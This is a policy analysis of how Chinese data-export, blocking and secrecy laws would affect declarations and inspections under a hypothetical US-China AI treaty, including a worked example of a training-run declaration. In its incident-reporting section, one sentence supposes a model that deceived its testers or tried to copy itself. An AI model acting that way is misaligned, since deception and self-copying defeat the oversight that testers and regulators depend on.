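The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022) set out the procedure for sending important data abroad. The procedure would apply, for example, if a regulator had told a developer that its training logs were important data and the developer wanted to send extracts to the treaty secretariat.

1. The developer assesses the risks itself, including whether the export is necessary and whether the recipient can protect the data.
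2. It sends an application, the self-assessment and its draft contract with the recipient to the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the file is complete.
3. The national Administration has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
4. The Administration brings in the relevant ministries and specialist agencies and reaches a decision within 45 working days. It may extend this period for complicated cases, and the Measures set no upper limit on the extension.
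5. A developer that disagrees with the result can ask for reconsideration within 15 working days. The Administration reviews its own decision, and the second result is final.

The government's security assessment takes up to 57 working days, or between 11 and 12 weeks, after the developer finishes its own assessment, provided the file is complete and there is no extension. As with the secrecy procedure, a declaration made well ahead could probably wait that long, but an urgent warning could not.

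Under Article 8, officials weigh the lawfulness and necessity of the export, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the risk of leaks and the contract's protections. They also consider the laws and cybersecurity environment of the recipient's country, and whether the recipient meets Chinese data protection standards. If the treaty secretariat were based in the United States, Chinese officials would therefore have to assess American law and network security before approving any export to it.

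The contract must state where the recipient will keep the data, for how long and for what purpose, and it must restrict transfers to anyone else. The reference agreement depends on such transfers because the secretariat has to tell the American government enough to show that China is complying. The contract would therefore have to specify which findings the secretariat could pass on and in what detail.

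An approval originally lasted two years but, according to the law firm Hunton, now lasts three and can be extended. A multi-year approval could suit regular declarations well, because it could cover a series of reports with the same content, purpose and recipient. But the developer might have to apply again if the secretariat added a field to its form or the host country changed its data laws. The Administration can also order a developer to stop an approved export that no longer meets the requirements.

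### What the approval figures show

The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) reports that the Administration had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Only 44 involved important data, and seven of those failed. The 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, and officials let 325 of them (63.9 per cent) leave China. The share of items refused is more than twice the share of applications that failed, so officials must often have approved an application while refusing some of its items.

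The Administration approved more than 90 per cent of data exports in 2024, Chik reported in the South China Morning Post. Most failures were due to missing personal consent, and a few to weak arguments that exporting important data was necessary. A treaty duty should make it easier to prove that an export is necessary.

These numbers are good evidence that "important" doesn't mean "banned", but we can't infer much about AI from them, because the totals don't identify the items and companies with very sensitive data may never have applied. Satellite imagery, which has obvious military uses, is a better comparison. In May 2026 officials in Hainan completed China's first security assessment for exporting remote-sensing satellite data, according to CGTN's *China completes first remote sensing data export security review* (2026). Overlapping regulations and uncertainty about how sensitive the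 data were had held up such exports for years. Exports of training records would probably face the same two problems.

### Personal information

AI records often contain information about people. An incident report might quote a user's conversation with a model, and a data centre's entry log might hold staff face scans. The export procedure depends on how many people's information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The table is based on another Han Kun note, *数据跨境流动新规正式生效* (解, 陈 and 刘, 2024). Sensitive information includes biometric and health data.

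| Exports since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| More than 1 million people, not sensitive | Security assessment |
| More than 10,000 people, sensitive | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, not sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Up to 10,000 people, sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 100,000 people, not sensitive | None of the three |

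Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major transport networks, need a security assessment to send personal information abroad, no matter how many people it covers. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports that the Administration restated the two upper thresholds early this year.

A standard contract is a government template that the exporter signs with the recipient and files with the provincial cyberspace office. For certification, an accredited agency examines how the exporter protects personal information. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* describes exemptions from both procedures, and from the security assessment, for staff management, contracts with the person concerned and emergencies.

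A declaration that named a few dozen engineers would fall below every threshold, but an entry log with their face scans would need a standard contract or certification, as even a small export of sensitive information does. The secretariat could avoid most of these requirements by asking for job titles instead of names and removing users' details from incident reports. Article 35 of the Network Data Security Regulations also permits exports of personal information, though not of important data, when they are necessary to meet legal duties. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether those duties must arise under Chinese law, but a treaty that China had written into its own law should qualify either way.

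### Looser rules for trade, closer control of technology

Since March 2024 the Administration has mostly made ordinary business data exports easier. Under the 2022 Measures, a company needed an assessment once it had exported the non-sensitive personal information of 100,000 people, counted from the start of the previous year. The 2024 Provisions raised that number to 1 million and shortened the counting period. They also said that companies need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is. The Network Data Security Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, repeated that rule at the level of a State Council regulation.

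The 2024 Provisions also let free trade zones publish "negative lists" of the data that still need an export procedure. Companies in the zone can export any other data without going through a procedure. According to Chen (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Tianjin, Beijing, Shanghai and Hainan had all issued lists by February 2025. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai has since expanded its list.

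Beijing's 2024 list set out criteria for important data in AI training, among other fields. Under the municipal government's current filing guide, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026), public institutions as well as companies can apply, so a state research laboratory could use it, but every applicant must be registered in the zone. The benefit also depends on the industry and the data, according to China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026). A treaty covering the whole country could not rely on lists that apply only in particular zones.

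The lists are still a useful guide to what officials consider sensitive. For connected cars, the Beijing municipal government lists unpublished major vulnerabilities, the network layouts of critical infrastructure, and supply-chain data above a certain scale, including data on chips. If a regulator graded AI data in the same way, a warning about a serious weakness in a model and the wiring plan of a large cluster would both be important data.

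Supervision inside China has become more systematic. Holders of important data must assess their risks every year and report the type, quantity and location of the data they hold. Detailed rules for these assessments took effect on 20 August 2026, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* finds that the final text eased the burden on business but strengthened official supervision. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because Chinese regulators will already hold an inventory of any AI records that count as important data. The national authority could use that inventory to prepare declarations if the regulators were allowed to share it.

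Penalties have also become more visible. In 2025, after a data breach, the police penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to France without any of the required procedures. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first publicly reported penalty of its kind. Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, was then fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). The Data Security Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for a company that illegally exports important data and up to 1 million yuan for the staff responsible. A large AI developer could easily afford the company fine, but the personal fine would matter to an engineer deciding whether to release a log.

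The most direct change for AI came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, Global Times 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan 2026) summarises the details, as explained by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data, whatever their size. It would also set thresholds for large models: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or a place among the world's ten most capable. Public comment closed on 15 November.

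A separate rule already requires companies to register before exporting listed technology, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). If the draft became law, an inspector could take a copy of a model's weights only if the commerce ministry's procedure allowed it, even if the Cyberspace Administration had no objection. The draft does have one advantage for a treaty, which is that Chinese ministries would use training compute as a legal measure, as the reference agreement does, and would need some way to establish how much compute a developer had used.

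### Who would apply under a treaty

The Measures place the duty to apply for a security assessment on a "data handler" that sends abroad data from its operations in mainland China, but they don't define the term. The law firm Bird & Bird points to a draft regulation of November 2021, which defined a handler as whoever independently decides the purpose and means of handling data. A company sending payroll records to its head office clearly fits this definition, but a laboratory reporting a training run under a treaty may not, because the treaty would set the purpose of the report and probably its format.

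If the laboratory still reported directly to the treaty secretariat, it could follow the ordinary steps, but it would need a legal document with the secretariat that covered liability for breaches and how disputes would be settled. An international body that answers to two governments would be reluctant to accept liability towards a private company. The Measures allow "another document with legal effect" in place of a contract, so the two governments could perhaps write a standard form into the agreement, if the Administration accepted it as a document between the laboratory and the secretariat.

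In the reference agreement, the national authority sends the declaration. The authority would look more like the handler, since the state decided what to collect and why. Yet the Measures don't describe how one part of the central government would apply to another through a provincial office, and it is doubtful whether a ministry's official duties count as "operations". The Data Security Law has a separate chapter on state bodies, but it contains no export procedure. Article 38, in that chapter, requires state bodies to keep confidential any data they learn of in their work, including trade secrets, and forbids them to provide it to others illegally.

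A ministry probably does not have to follow the company procedure but does need some other legal basis for the transfer. It would then avoid the 57 working days, but the official who signs the declaration would have no approval to cite if someone later called the transfer illegal, and most officials would want one. Other laws and administrative regulations take precedence over the Measures, so a short domestic rule naming the exporter and the procedure could remove the doubt.

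Signing an agreement might not be enough to let data leave China. When the Data Security Law passed, China and the United States already had a memorandum on sharing evidence between their securities regulators. Tang and colleagues expected those exchanges to continue much as before, except that important and core data would have to meet the new law's requirements. This was a forecast made before the Measures existed, but the law has no general exception for data that one government gives another. Article 36, the blocking provision, also requires separate approval if the recipient counts as a foreign judicial or law enforcement body.

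Urgent warnings that contain important data also have no quick route out of China. The emergency exemption covers personal information when someone's life, health or property is at risk, but there is no published equivalent for important data. The Administration, like the secrecy offices, would have to decide in advance what these warnings may contain.

### Reading data from abroad

Data can count as exported without leaving their server. In the Cyberspace Administration's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* (2022), an official told reporters that data stored in China are exported if organisations or people abroad can access them. A draft guideline for car data from China's Ministry of Transport, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), applies the same rule to querying, retrieving and downloading. If the secretariat's analysts in Geneva could log in to a Chinese data centre and read its training records, the operator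 would be exporting those records, even if the analysts could not copy them.

Under the Administration's October 2025 guidance, data are not exported if a foreign organisation's staff read them in China and don't transfer them abroad, because "overseas" refers to the place of access. An agreement could therefore set up a reading room in Beijing, where the secretariat's staff would examine detailed logs and send only a short finding abroad. The logs would then need no security assessment, although the finding might. The secrecy rules would still apply in the reading room.

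The draft technology catalogue treats online access differently. Foreign users could keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the controls would apply to transferring the technology and not to offering a service, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A tester in Washington could therefore put thousands of questions to a Chinese model without the developer needing a technology export licence, but could open the model's training log only after a security assessment if the log was important data. So testing a model's behaviour from abroad may be legally easier than checking how much compute was used to train it.

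An inspector who photographs a log in Beijing and emails the picture to the secretariat has plainly sent data abroad. The Administration's published guidance doesn't cover an inspector who reads the log, flies home and writes down the total from memory.

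## The ban on giving data to foreign authorities without approval

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, the blocking provision, applies based on who receives the data, whereas the need for a security assessment depends mainly on what the data is. A laboratory could email an ordinary training log to a business partner abroad without approval, but it would need official approval to give the same log to a foreign prosecutor. For an AI agreement, the main question is whether the treaty secretariat or a foreign AI regulator counts as a recipient the article covers.

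### What Article 36 covers

The article's first sentence requires Chinese officials to handle requests for data from foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies according to Chinese law and China's treaties and agreements, or the principle of equality and reciprocity. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data*, a law firm's note, infers that officials will consider how the other country has treated Chinese requests. The article's second sentence forbids any organisation or individual in China to give such bodies data stored in the country unless the competent Chinese authorities approve.

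The ban seems to apply to data of every grade, so reporting chip numbers in broad bands wouldn't take a declaration outside it.

Whether the ban applies depends more on where data is stored than on where it was generated. *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021) says the ban does not generally cover data that a company generates in China but collects and keeps on servers abroad. Moving existing records abroad before handing them over is riskier. Zhou, Li and Chen would still seek approval if the company expected a foreign authority to become involved. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) finds no clear answer for data that left China earlier for some other reason.

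Legislators widened one part of the article during drafting and narrowed another. The first two drafts did not say where the person providing the data had to be, but the final text covers only those in China. If a foreign parent company takes the data itself, its Chinese subsidiary's liability probably depends on whether the subsidiary controlled the data, knew about the transfer or consented to it. A Chinese laboratory that gave foreign analysts a login to its servers would find it hard to deny involvement.

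The wider change is that the final law also covers data that a company volunteers. Both drafts, of July 2020 and April 2021, restricted giving data to foreign authorities only when those authorities asked for it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that reports its own suspected bribery to American prosecutors, and they think even routine financial filings with the US securities regulator need approval. Under the drafts, a Chinese developer could have argued that it was free to warn a foreign AI regulator about a dangerous model on its own initiative, but under the final law it would need approval if the regulator counts as a law enforcement body.

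Article 48 sets the penalties:

| Violation | Company | Staff responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Warning; fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| With serious consequences | Fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan; possible suspension of business or loss of licence | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

The first draft had no penalty, and the second capped the fine for companies at 1 million yuan. Even the final cap is only half the maximum company fine for illegally exporting important data. A large AI developer would worry much more about losing its licence than about the fine.

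### Two related laws and the missing approval office

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is almost identical to the blocking provision but applies to personal information. An incident report that quoted a user could therefore need approval under both laws, and removing the user's details would avoid only the Article 41 requirement.

The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 is older and narrower. Article 4 forbids anyone in China to give evidence or assistance to a foreign country for criminal proceedings without official consent. It would matter if, say, American prosecutors wanted a Chinese data centre's records in a chip-smuggling case. Lawyers complained at the time that the law had no penalties. Article 48 of the Data Security Law has since partly remedied this.

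The 2018 law now has a working procedure, set out in implementing rules that seven central bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, the foreign ministry and the Ministry of State Security, issued in April 2024. CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), an article by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, describes how it works. A company that receives a direct request from a foreign criminal authority must report it within 30 days to a Review Office under the Ministry of Justice, which decides whether to insist on a formal request between governments. A company that wants to volunteer evidence to protect its own interests must apply to the same office. The office has 60 days to decide after it accepts the application, or longer in complicated cases.

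If the Review Office approves, the company does not need a separate security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration, but if it refuses, the company cannot use the ordinary export procedure to send the evidence instead. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar arrangement in which one office's decision binds the others.

Until 2023, a company that wanted to give evidence to a foreign court in a civil case applied to a Justice Ministry centre, which consulted the Supreme People's Court and the Cyberspace Administration. In 2024 the centre stopped reviewing evidence for arbitration. By July 2025 it had stopped reviewing civil evidence altogether, and told lawyers that evidence without state secrets should go through the ordinary export procedure. CTILS says the company needs no further approval if the data falls below the thresholds for that procedure.

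That is surprisingly relaxed, since a foreign court is plainly a judicial body. It suggests that officials apply Article 36 less strictly than its wording allows, at least in civil cases. But they could change their practice again without amending any law, and a treaty expected to last for years would need a firmer basis.

Neither procedure suits a request from a foreign regulator. Article 36 refers to "competent authorities" without naming them or setting a deadline, and the Review Office deals with criminal evidence. American inspection of Chinese companies' audit papers eventually got a separate arrangement, but there is none for AI records. A developer that wanted approval to answer a foreign AI regulator would therefore first have to find out which ministry could give it.

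### Is a treaty secretariat a law enforcement body?

The Data Security Law does not define "foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies". Legal commentary has focused on courts, prosecutors and financial regulators, so any argument about whether the term covers a treaty secretariat has to rely on the law's wording and on how officials treat other recipients of data.

There is a good case that the secretariat in the reference agreement falls outside the ban. It is hard to call the secretariat "foreign" when China would govern it jointly with the United States. The article's reference to reciprocity also implies that the recipient belongs to a country that could answer a Chinese request in return. And the secretariat would only compare records and report the result to the two governments, which would decide what to do. It would not try, fine or prosecute anyone.

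A cautious Chinese lawyer could reply that "law enforcement" is broad enough to include the secretariat. Zhou and colleagues think a literal reading could cover any executive branch body of the US government. If a routine filing with a securities regulator counts as giving data to law enforcement, a record that might prove a treaty violation looks at least as sensitive. The secretariat would also pass findings to the US government, whose export control and sanctions agencies might want to read them. CTILS warns companies against sending evidence for a criminal case through foreign lawyers or affiliates to avoid the judicial assistance rules, and officials could extend that reasoning to an international body.

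The narrower reading seems better for routine declarations. It weakens once the secretariat suspects a breach and requests managed access, because asking questions and collecting records then looks more like an investigation. It would be weakest if American agencies could use the secretariat's files to punish individual Chinese companies. A rule limiting the files to treaty purposes would therefore strengthen the argument that Article 36 doesn't apply.

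A foreign country's AI regulator that can fine developers or block models is probably a law enforcement body, at least when it investigates a violation. It is less clear whether it counts as one when a developer is only applying for permission to sell a model. Clifford Chance raised the same question about tax, competition and financial regulators that receive filings for clearance or registration, and found no clear answer.

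A safety institute that only tests models has a stronger argument that it falls outside the ban, because it enforces nothing. But if it belonged to a ministry that also enforced chip export controls, a Chinese developer would reasonably ask who else could read the test results. The institute's legal separation from the ministry's investigators might matter more than its name.

The treaty wording in Article 36 helps with part of this problem. If an AI treaty provided for requests, Chinese officials would have a clear legal basis for answering them, even if the secretariat counted as a law enforcement body. They would not need to show that the United States had answered similar Chinese requests.

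But the wording still requires approval. The second sentence makes no exception for treaties, so a laboratory could not assume that China's signature allowed it to send its logs directly to the secretariat. The reference to treaties also appears only in the sentence about requests, while declarations and incident warnings would often be sent without a request. It is also unclear whether a political statement, such as the two governments' texts of September 2026 on an incident channel, would count as a treaty or agreement.

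Sending declarations through the national authority reduces the difficulty, because the state would then be providing the data. Officials could treat the authority's decision to send a declaration as the approval that Article 36 requires. This works only if the authority counts as "competent", which another ministry could dispute until a law or regulation settled it.

### Foreign courts and missing evidence

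Foreign courts have rarely accepted a blocking law as a full excuse for withholding evidence. The leading American case arose after an aircraft made by the French company Aérospatiale crashed in Iowa. The company argued that French law forbade it to hand over documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts request evidence from one another. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts need not use the convention first. Judges must weigh the interests of the countries involved, but they can still order disclosure despite a foreign ban.

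Courts have taken the same approach with Chinese companies. According to CTILS, American courts expect a company to show exactly which Chinese provision conflicts with the order, and may demand expert evidence if the company says a document is a state secret. The Personal Information Protection Law requires individuals' consent to exports of their data, except where the data is needed to meet "statutory duties". In one case, a court read that phrase to include duties under American law. Chinese lawyers have criticised the ruling. It shows how far a foreign court may go in interpreting Chinese law for itself, although it does not concern the separate approval in Article 41.

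The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually assumes the worst when evidence is missing. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* traces this practice through 15 years of trade disputes. In a 2010–2011 case about coated paper, Chinese banks withheld loan records, citing confidentiality rules. The Commission replaced the missing figures with much higher interest rates from elsewhere, including those for lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies. The companies challenged the decision in the EU courts and lost.

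A treaty secretariat could not fine a laboratory, but it could draw the same kind of inference from a missing training log. The inference would be weaker if China's approval procedure was known to be slow, because honest and cheating parties would then both be late. It would help to know whether and when the laboratory had applied for approval.

### The Nuctech dispute

The question of approval mattered in the best-documented clash over data held in China, which involved Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese company that makes security scanners. In April 2024 European Commission officials made unannounced visits to Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The regulation lets the Commission investigate whether support from a foreign government gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe.

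The officials asked for several employees' email accounts. The employees were Chinese citizens, and the emails were on the parent company's servers in China, according to Linklaters' *Data tug of war*. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law and other Chinese rules. A company that obstructs such an inspection can be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay (Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*). For most large companies, that would be far more than the 5 million yuan maximum under Article 48.

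Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demands while it challenged them, and the court refused in August 2024. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) reports that the court found no evidence that the European subsidiaries were unable to access the data in China. A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation* adds that the court found Nuctech had not shown that Chinese fines would threaten its survival, and that the Chinese criminal provisions Nuctech cited applied only to disclosure without prior authorisation.

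Article 36 permits disclosure with approval, so a Chinese company cannot easily present it as an absolute ban, at least until the company has applied and been refused. But the article does not name an approval office, so the company may have difficulty obtaining the refusal it needs.

Nuctech eventually handed over digital information, but told judges at a hearing in April 2026 that it had done so "under duress" from EU officials, at the risk of breaking the Data Security Law (Crofts 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The judges asked whether the way the company had organised its computer systems might undermine the EU's powers. The company's main legal challenge and the Commission's investigation were both still open when Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* was written.

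### The 2026 rules against foreign jurisdiction

On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice announced that the European Commission's demands for information in China were an improper use of jurisdiction outside EU territory. It said that no organisation or individual may carry them out or help to do so. This was the first use of State Council Decree 835, a regulation that took effect on 7 April.

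The decree lets the government block a particular foreign measure. Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice and other departments consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. They may then publish their finding. A Chinese company that still needs to comply with the measure can apply for an exemption. *State Council Decree 835*, a note by the law firm CMS written after a second case in August, found no public example of how exemptions work.

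Commentators disagree about whether the May announcement was a prohibition order. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* treats it as one, but CMS says that the ministry had not yet publicly issued one under the decree. The distinction affects penalties. Zhao and Zhu's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) says that a company that ignores an announcement can face lawsuits from Chinese businesses it has harmed, but faces administrative penalties only if it violates a prohibition order addressed to it. Those penalties include fines and restrictions on trade, travel and data transfers.

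The right to sue could matter for AI even without a prohibition order. Suppose a foreign regulator demanded that a cloud provider hand over a Chinese developer's training records, and the ministry announced that the demand was improper. If the provider complied, the developer could sue it in China. CMS notes that the ministry's announcements may also affect suppliers, customers and banks that receive requests for information.

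In the second case, on 19 August, the ministry made the same finding about the EU's investigation of the Chinese online retailer JD.com's plan to buy the German retailer Ceconomy. *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (闫, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman said the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case. The announcement did not specify which requests went too far, so banks could not tell from it which ones they could still answer. It also did not stop the EU from continuing the investigation with other evidence.

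Earlier rules from March 2025, which implement the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, are less relevant to an AI agreement because they deal mainly with retaliation against foreign sanctions. However, CISTEC notes that officials can restrict data transfers to companies that disregard China's countermeasures.

Decree 835 makes the Chinese government's refusal explicit, but that may not protect a company abroad. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, argues that EU law has no general defence for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. Under a treaty, however, the Chinese government would itself be a party, so if it blocked a record it had promised to provide, the other side would blame Beijing rather than the laboratory.

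An international organisation can still count as "foreign" under such rules, since the decree concerns measures by foreign states and the ministry applied it to the European Union. The secretariat's better argument is that China would help govern it and would have agreed to its powers. A request within those powers could hardly violate international law, which is one of the tests in Article 6. A request that went beyond them might face the same objection the ministry made to the EU, that the information sought was broad and unnecessary.

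Article 4 of the decree lists treaties, diplomatic channels and talks between authorities as ways to resolve competing claims of jurisdiction, according to the text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). This favors an agreed procedure over a unilateral demand, but it doesn't exempt data from the blocking provision. Article 19, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, defers to the laws on data security and judicial assistance where those laws provide otherwise. A company exempted under the decree might therefore still need approval under Article 36.

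## Reporting models, incidents and software vulnerabilities

Chinese officials already collect a good deal of information about AI companies, so a national authority that had to declare a training run would have something to work from. But their records cover public services better than training runs, and officials still need a legal basis for sending a record abroad.

### What the authorities already collect

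Before a company in China offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办). A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model registers the product separately with its local cyberspace office. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Launched applications must show the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so the existence of a commercial model is public.

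Companies also have to assess the security of their services. In Guangdong, which has 195 filed models, a joint laboratory has built a testing system with about a million questions. 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) reports that the system is used for companies' self-assessments, checks on their filings and inspections of services already in use. Officials there presumably have comparable test results for many models.

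But the filing requirement applies to services, not training runs. Companies normally file after training, while the reference agreement requires a declaration beforehand. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research might have nothing to file. Some companies that offer public services have also skipped filing, and a campaign that the Cyberspace Administration began in April 2026 was aimed partly at them. By the time it reported on the campaign in July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents for various violations.

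The police also collect information. The Ministry of Public Security's Decree 176, in force since 1 October 2026, replaced narrower inspection rules from 2018. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) says that police may now check how companies classify data, how safe their algorithms are, what computing assets they hold and what they send abroad. Inspectors could probably use these powers to find out how many chips a data centre contains, although ChinaTechNews does not list chip counts among the items they may check.

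On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published findings from its 2026 inspections of filed and registered AI models and services. More than 60 per cent of companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers and knew nothing about either. More than 200 AI services had not carried out the cybersecurity grading that Chinese law requires. Inspectors also found models that leaked personal information or internal passwords.

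It is unclear how representative these results are. Faisal (2026) notes in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that the bureau did not say how many companies it inspected, name any of them or announce penalties. If the police chose companies they already suspected, the problems may be less common across the industry.

Still, the results matter for a treaty because the state cannot pass on facts that a developer never recorded. The bureau concluded that most operators focus on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and lack verifiable control over outputs and data. It described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of security. It also told companies to keep records that trace training data from source to use, and warned that being unable to prove they followed a rule may count against them. The reference agreement needs companies to keep similar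 records of chips and compute, so that they can prove compliance.

Incident reporting is less well suited to AI. The Data Security Law requires companies to report data security incidents to the authorities, and Yin and colleagues describe a further duty to activate a response plan and contain the damage. The theft of model weights would plainly qualify as an incident. A company might not have to report a model that deceived its testers or tried to copy itself if no data leaked and no network was damaged. A treaty on AI incidents would probably need its own definition of an incident, which Chinese regulators would have to write into domestic rules.

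### One declaration, field by field

Suppose a private Chinese developer plans a 58-day training run of 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It intends to sell the model as a general assistant. The developer reports these facts and the location of the data centre to the national authority. It later reports the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks.

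No published catalogue settles how Chinese officials would treat each field, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the legal texts.

| Field | Do officials already have it? | Rules that could restrict it | Would they apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if it has filed a service | State secrets, if the project is classified | Very unlikely |
| Location | Probably | Important data; state secrets, if the site does military work | Unlikely for the city, possible for the exact address |
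| Chip count | Perhaps, from inspections | Important data; state secrets | Uncertain for one site, likely for a national total |
| Training compute | Doubtful before the run | Important data; science and technology secrets | Uncertain, more likely with state funding |
| Dates | Doubtful before the run | Science and technology secrets, if the run is part of a state project | Unlikely |
| Intended use | Yes, once the developer files the service | State secrets, for military or intelligence use | Very unlikely for a consumer product |
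| Dangerous-capability results | Partly | Important data; vulnerability rules | Likely for detailed results |

Sending the report through the authority complicates disclosure for every row of the table. The figures could become work secrets in the process, and the authority could pass on trade secrets only if the developer consented or a legal rule allowed it.

The answers would change if the army rented a fifth of the same cluster. The developer's name would still be harmless to disclose, but the exact address and chip count would now describe a military facility as well as a commercial one. An honest statement of intended use would reveal the army's involvement, and omitting it would make the declaration misleading. Declarations could instead cover the purpose of each training run rather than each building, but the secretariat would then learn less about what else the chips could do.

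Test results are the most difficult field to report. They may count as important data because they bear on AI security, and a full test record may contain the instructions that make a model dangerous. A foreign government would learn something useful from a short statement that a model failed a biological weapons test. But if it received the transcript, it could also learn how to repeat the result, as could anyone who stole the file. Chinese officials would have good reason to withhold the transcript, and American officials would probably withhold one of theirs too.

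Domestic testing may not have produced the results needed for this field, so missing tests may be as much of an obstacle as secrecy. The Guangdong laboratory rates models on qualities such as fairness, robustness and reliability, and the police say that companies concentrate on forbidden content. A model can pass such tests without anyone having checked whether it can break into a power company's network.

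On this reading, the authority could send the developer's name, the city, the dates and the purpose with little legal risk. Someone would have to decide whether to send the chip count and compute, and verification depends mainly on those two figures.

### How three figures reveal a fourth

Even if officials cleared every field separately, the declaration would give away something that appears in none of them. It is the share of chip speed achieved, which engineers call utilisation:

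utilisation = compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × seconds)

In a run of 58 days, or about 5.01 million seconds, 50,000 chips working at full speed would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer declared 10²⁶, so its utilisation was about 40 per cent. This calculation requires only the declared run length, number of chips and total operations, plus the chip speed from the manufacturer's data sheet.

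Utilisation is a valuable industrial secret. A competitor that achieved only 30 per cent on the same hardware would need about 66,500 chips to finish the same run in 58 days, or would take about 77 days with 50,000 chips. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably regard the figure as a matter of national interest as well as a trade secret.

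The calculation is unreliable unless the analyst knows which number format the laboratory used, because chips work faster with less precise formats. If the relevant speed were 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same declaration would imply a utilisation of only 20 per cent. The analyst also has to assume that all 50,000 chips worked on this run throughout. With a new Chinese chip, whose speed might be unpublished, the risk is instead that the declaration would reveal roughly how fast the chip is. Anyone who guessed that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent could work out that the chip performs between 0.8 × 10¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

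Leaving out one of the three figures offers less protection than it seems to. If the developer had published its utilisation in a technical paper, any reader could calculate the figure of 50,000 chips from a declaration that gave only compute and dates. Satellite images and power records might also provide a rough chip count.

Declaring ranges works better. If the authority declared 40,000 to 60,000 chips, utilisation could be anywhere from 33 to 50 per cent. If it also declared a run of 50 to 70 days, utilisation could be anywhere from 28 to 58 per cent. However, the secretariat would have a weaker check on the compute figure. At 40 per cent utilisation, 60,000 chips running for 70 days perform about 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could exceed its declared compute by 45 per cent without contradicting the rest of the form.

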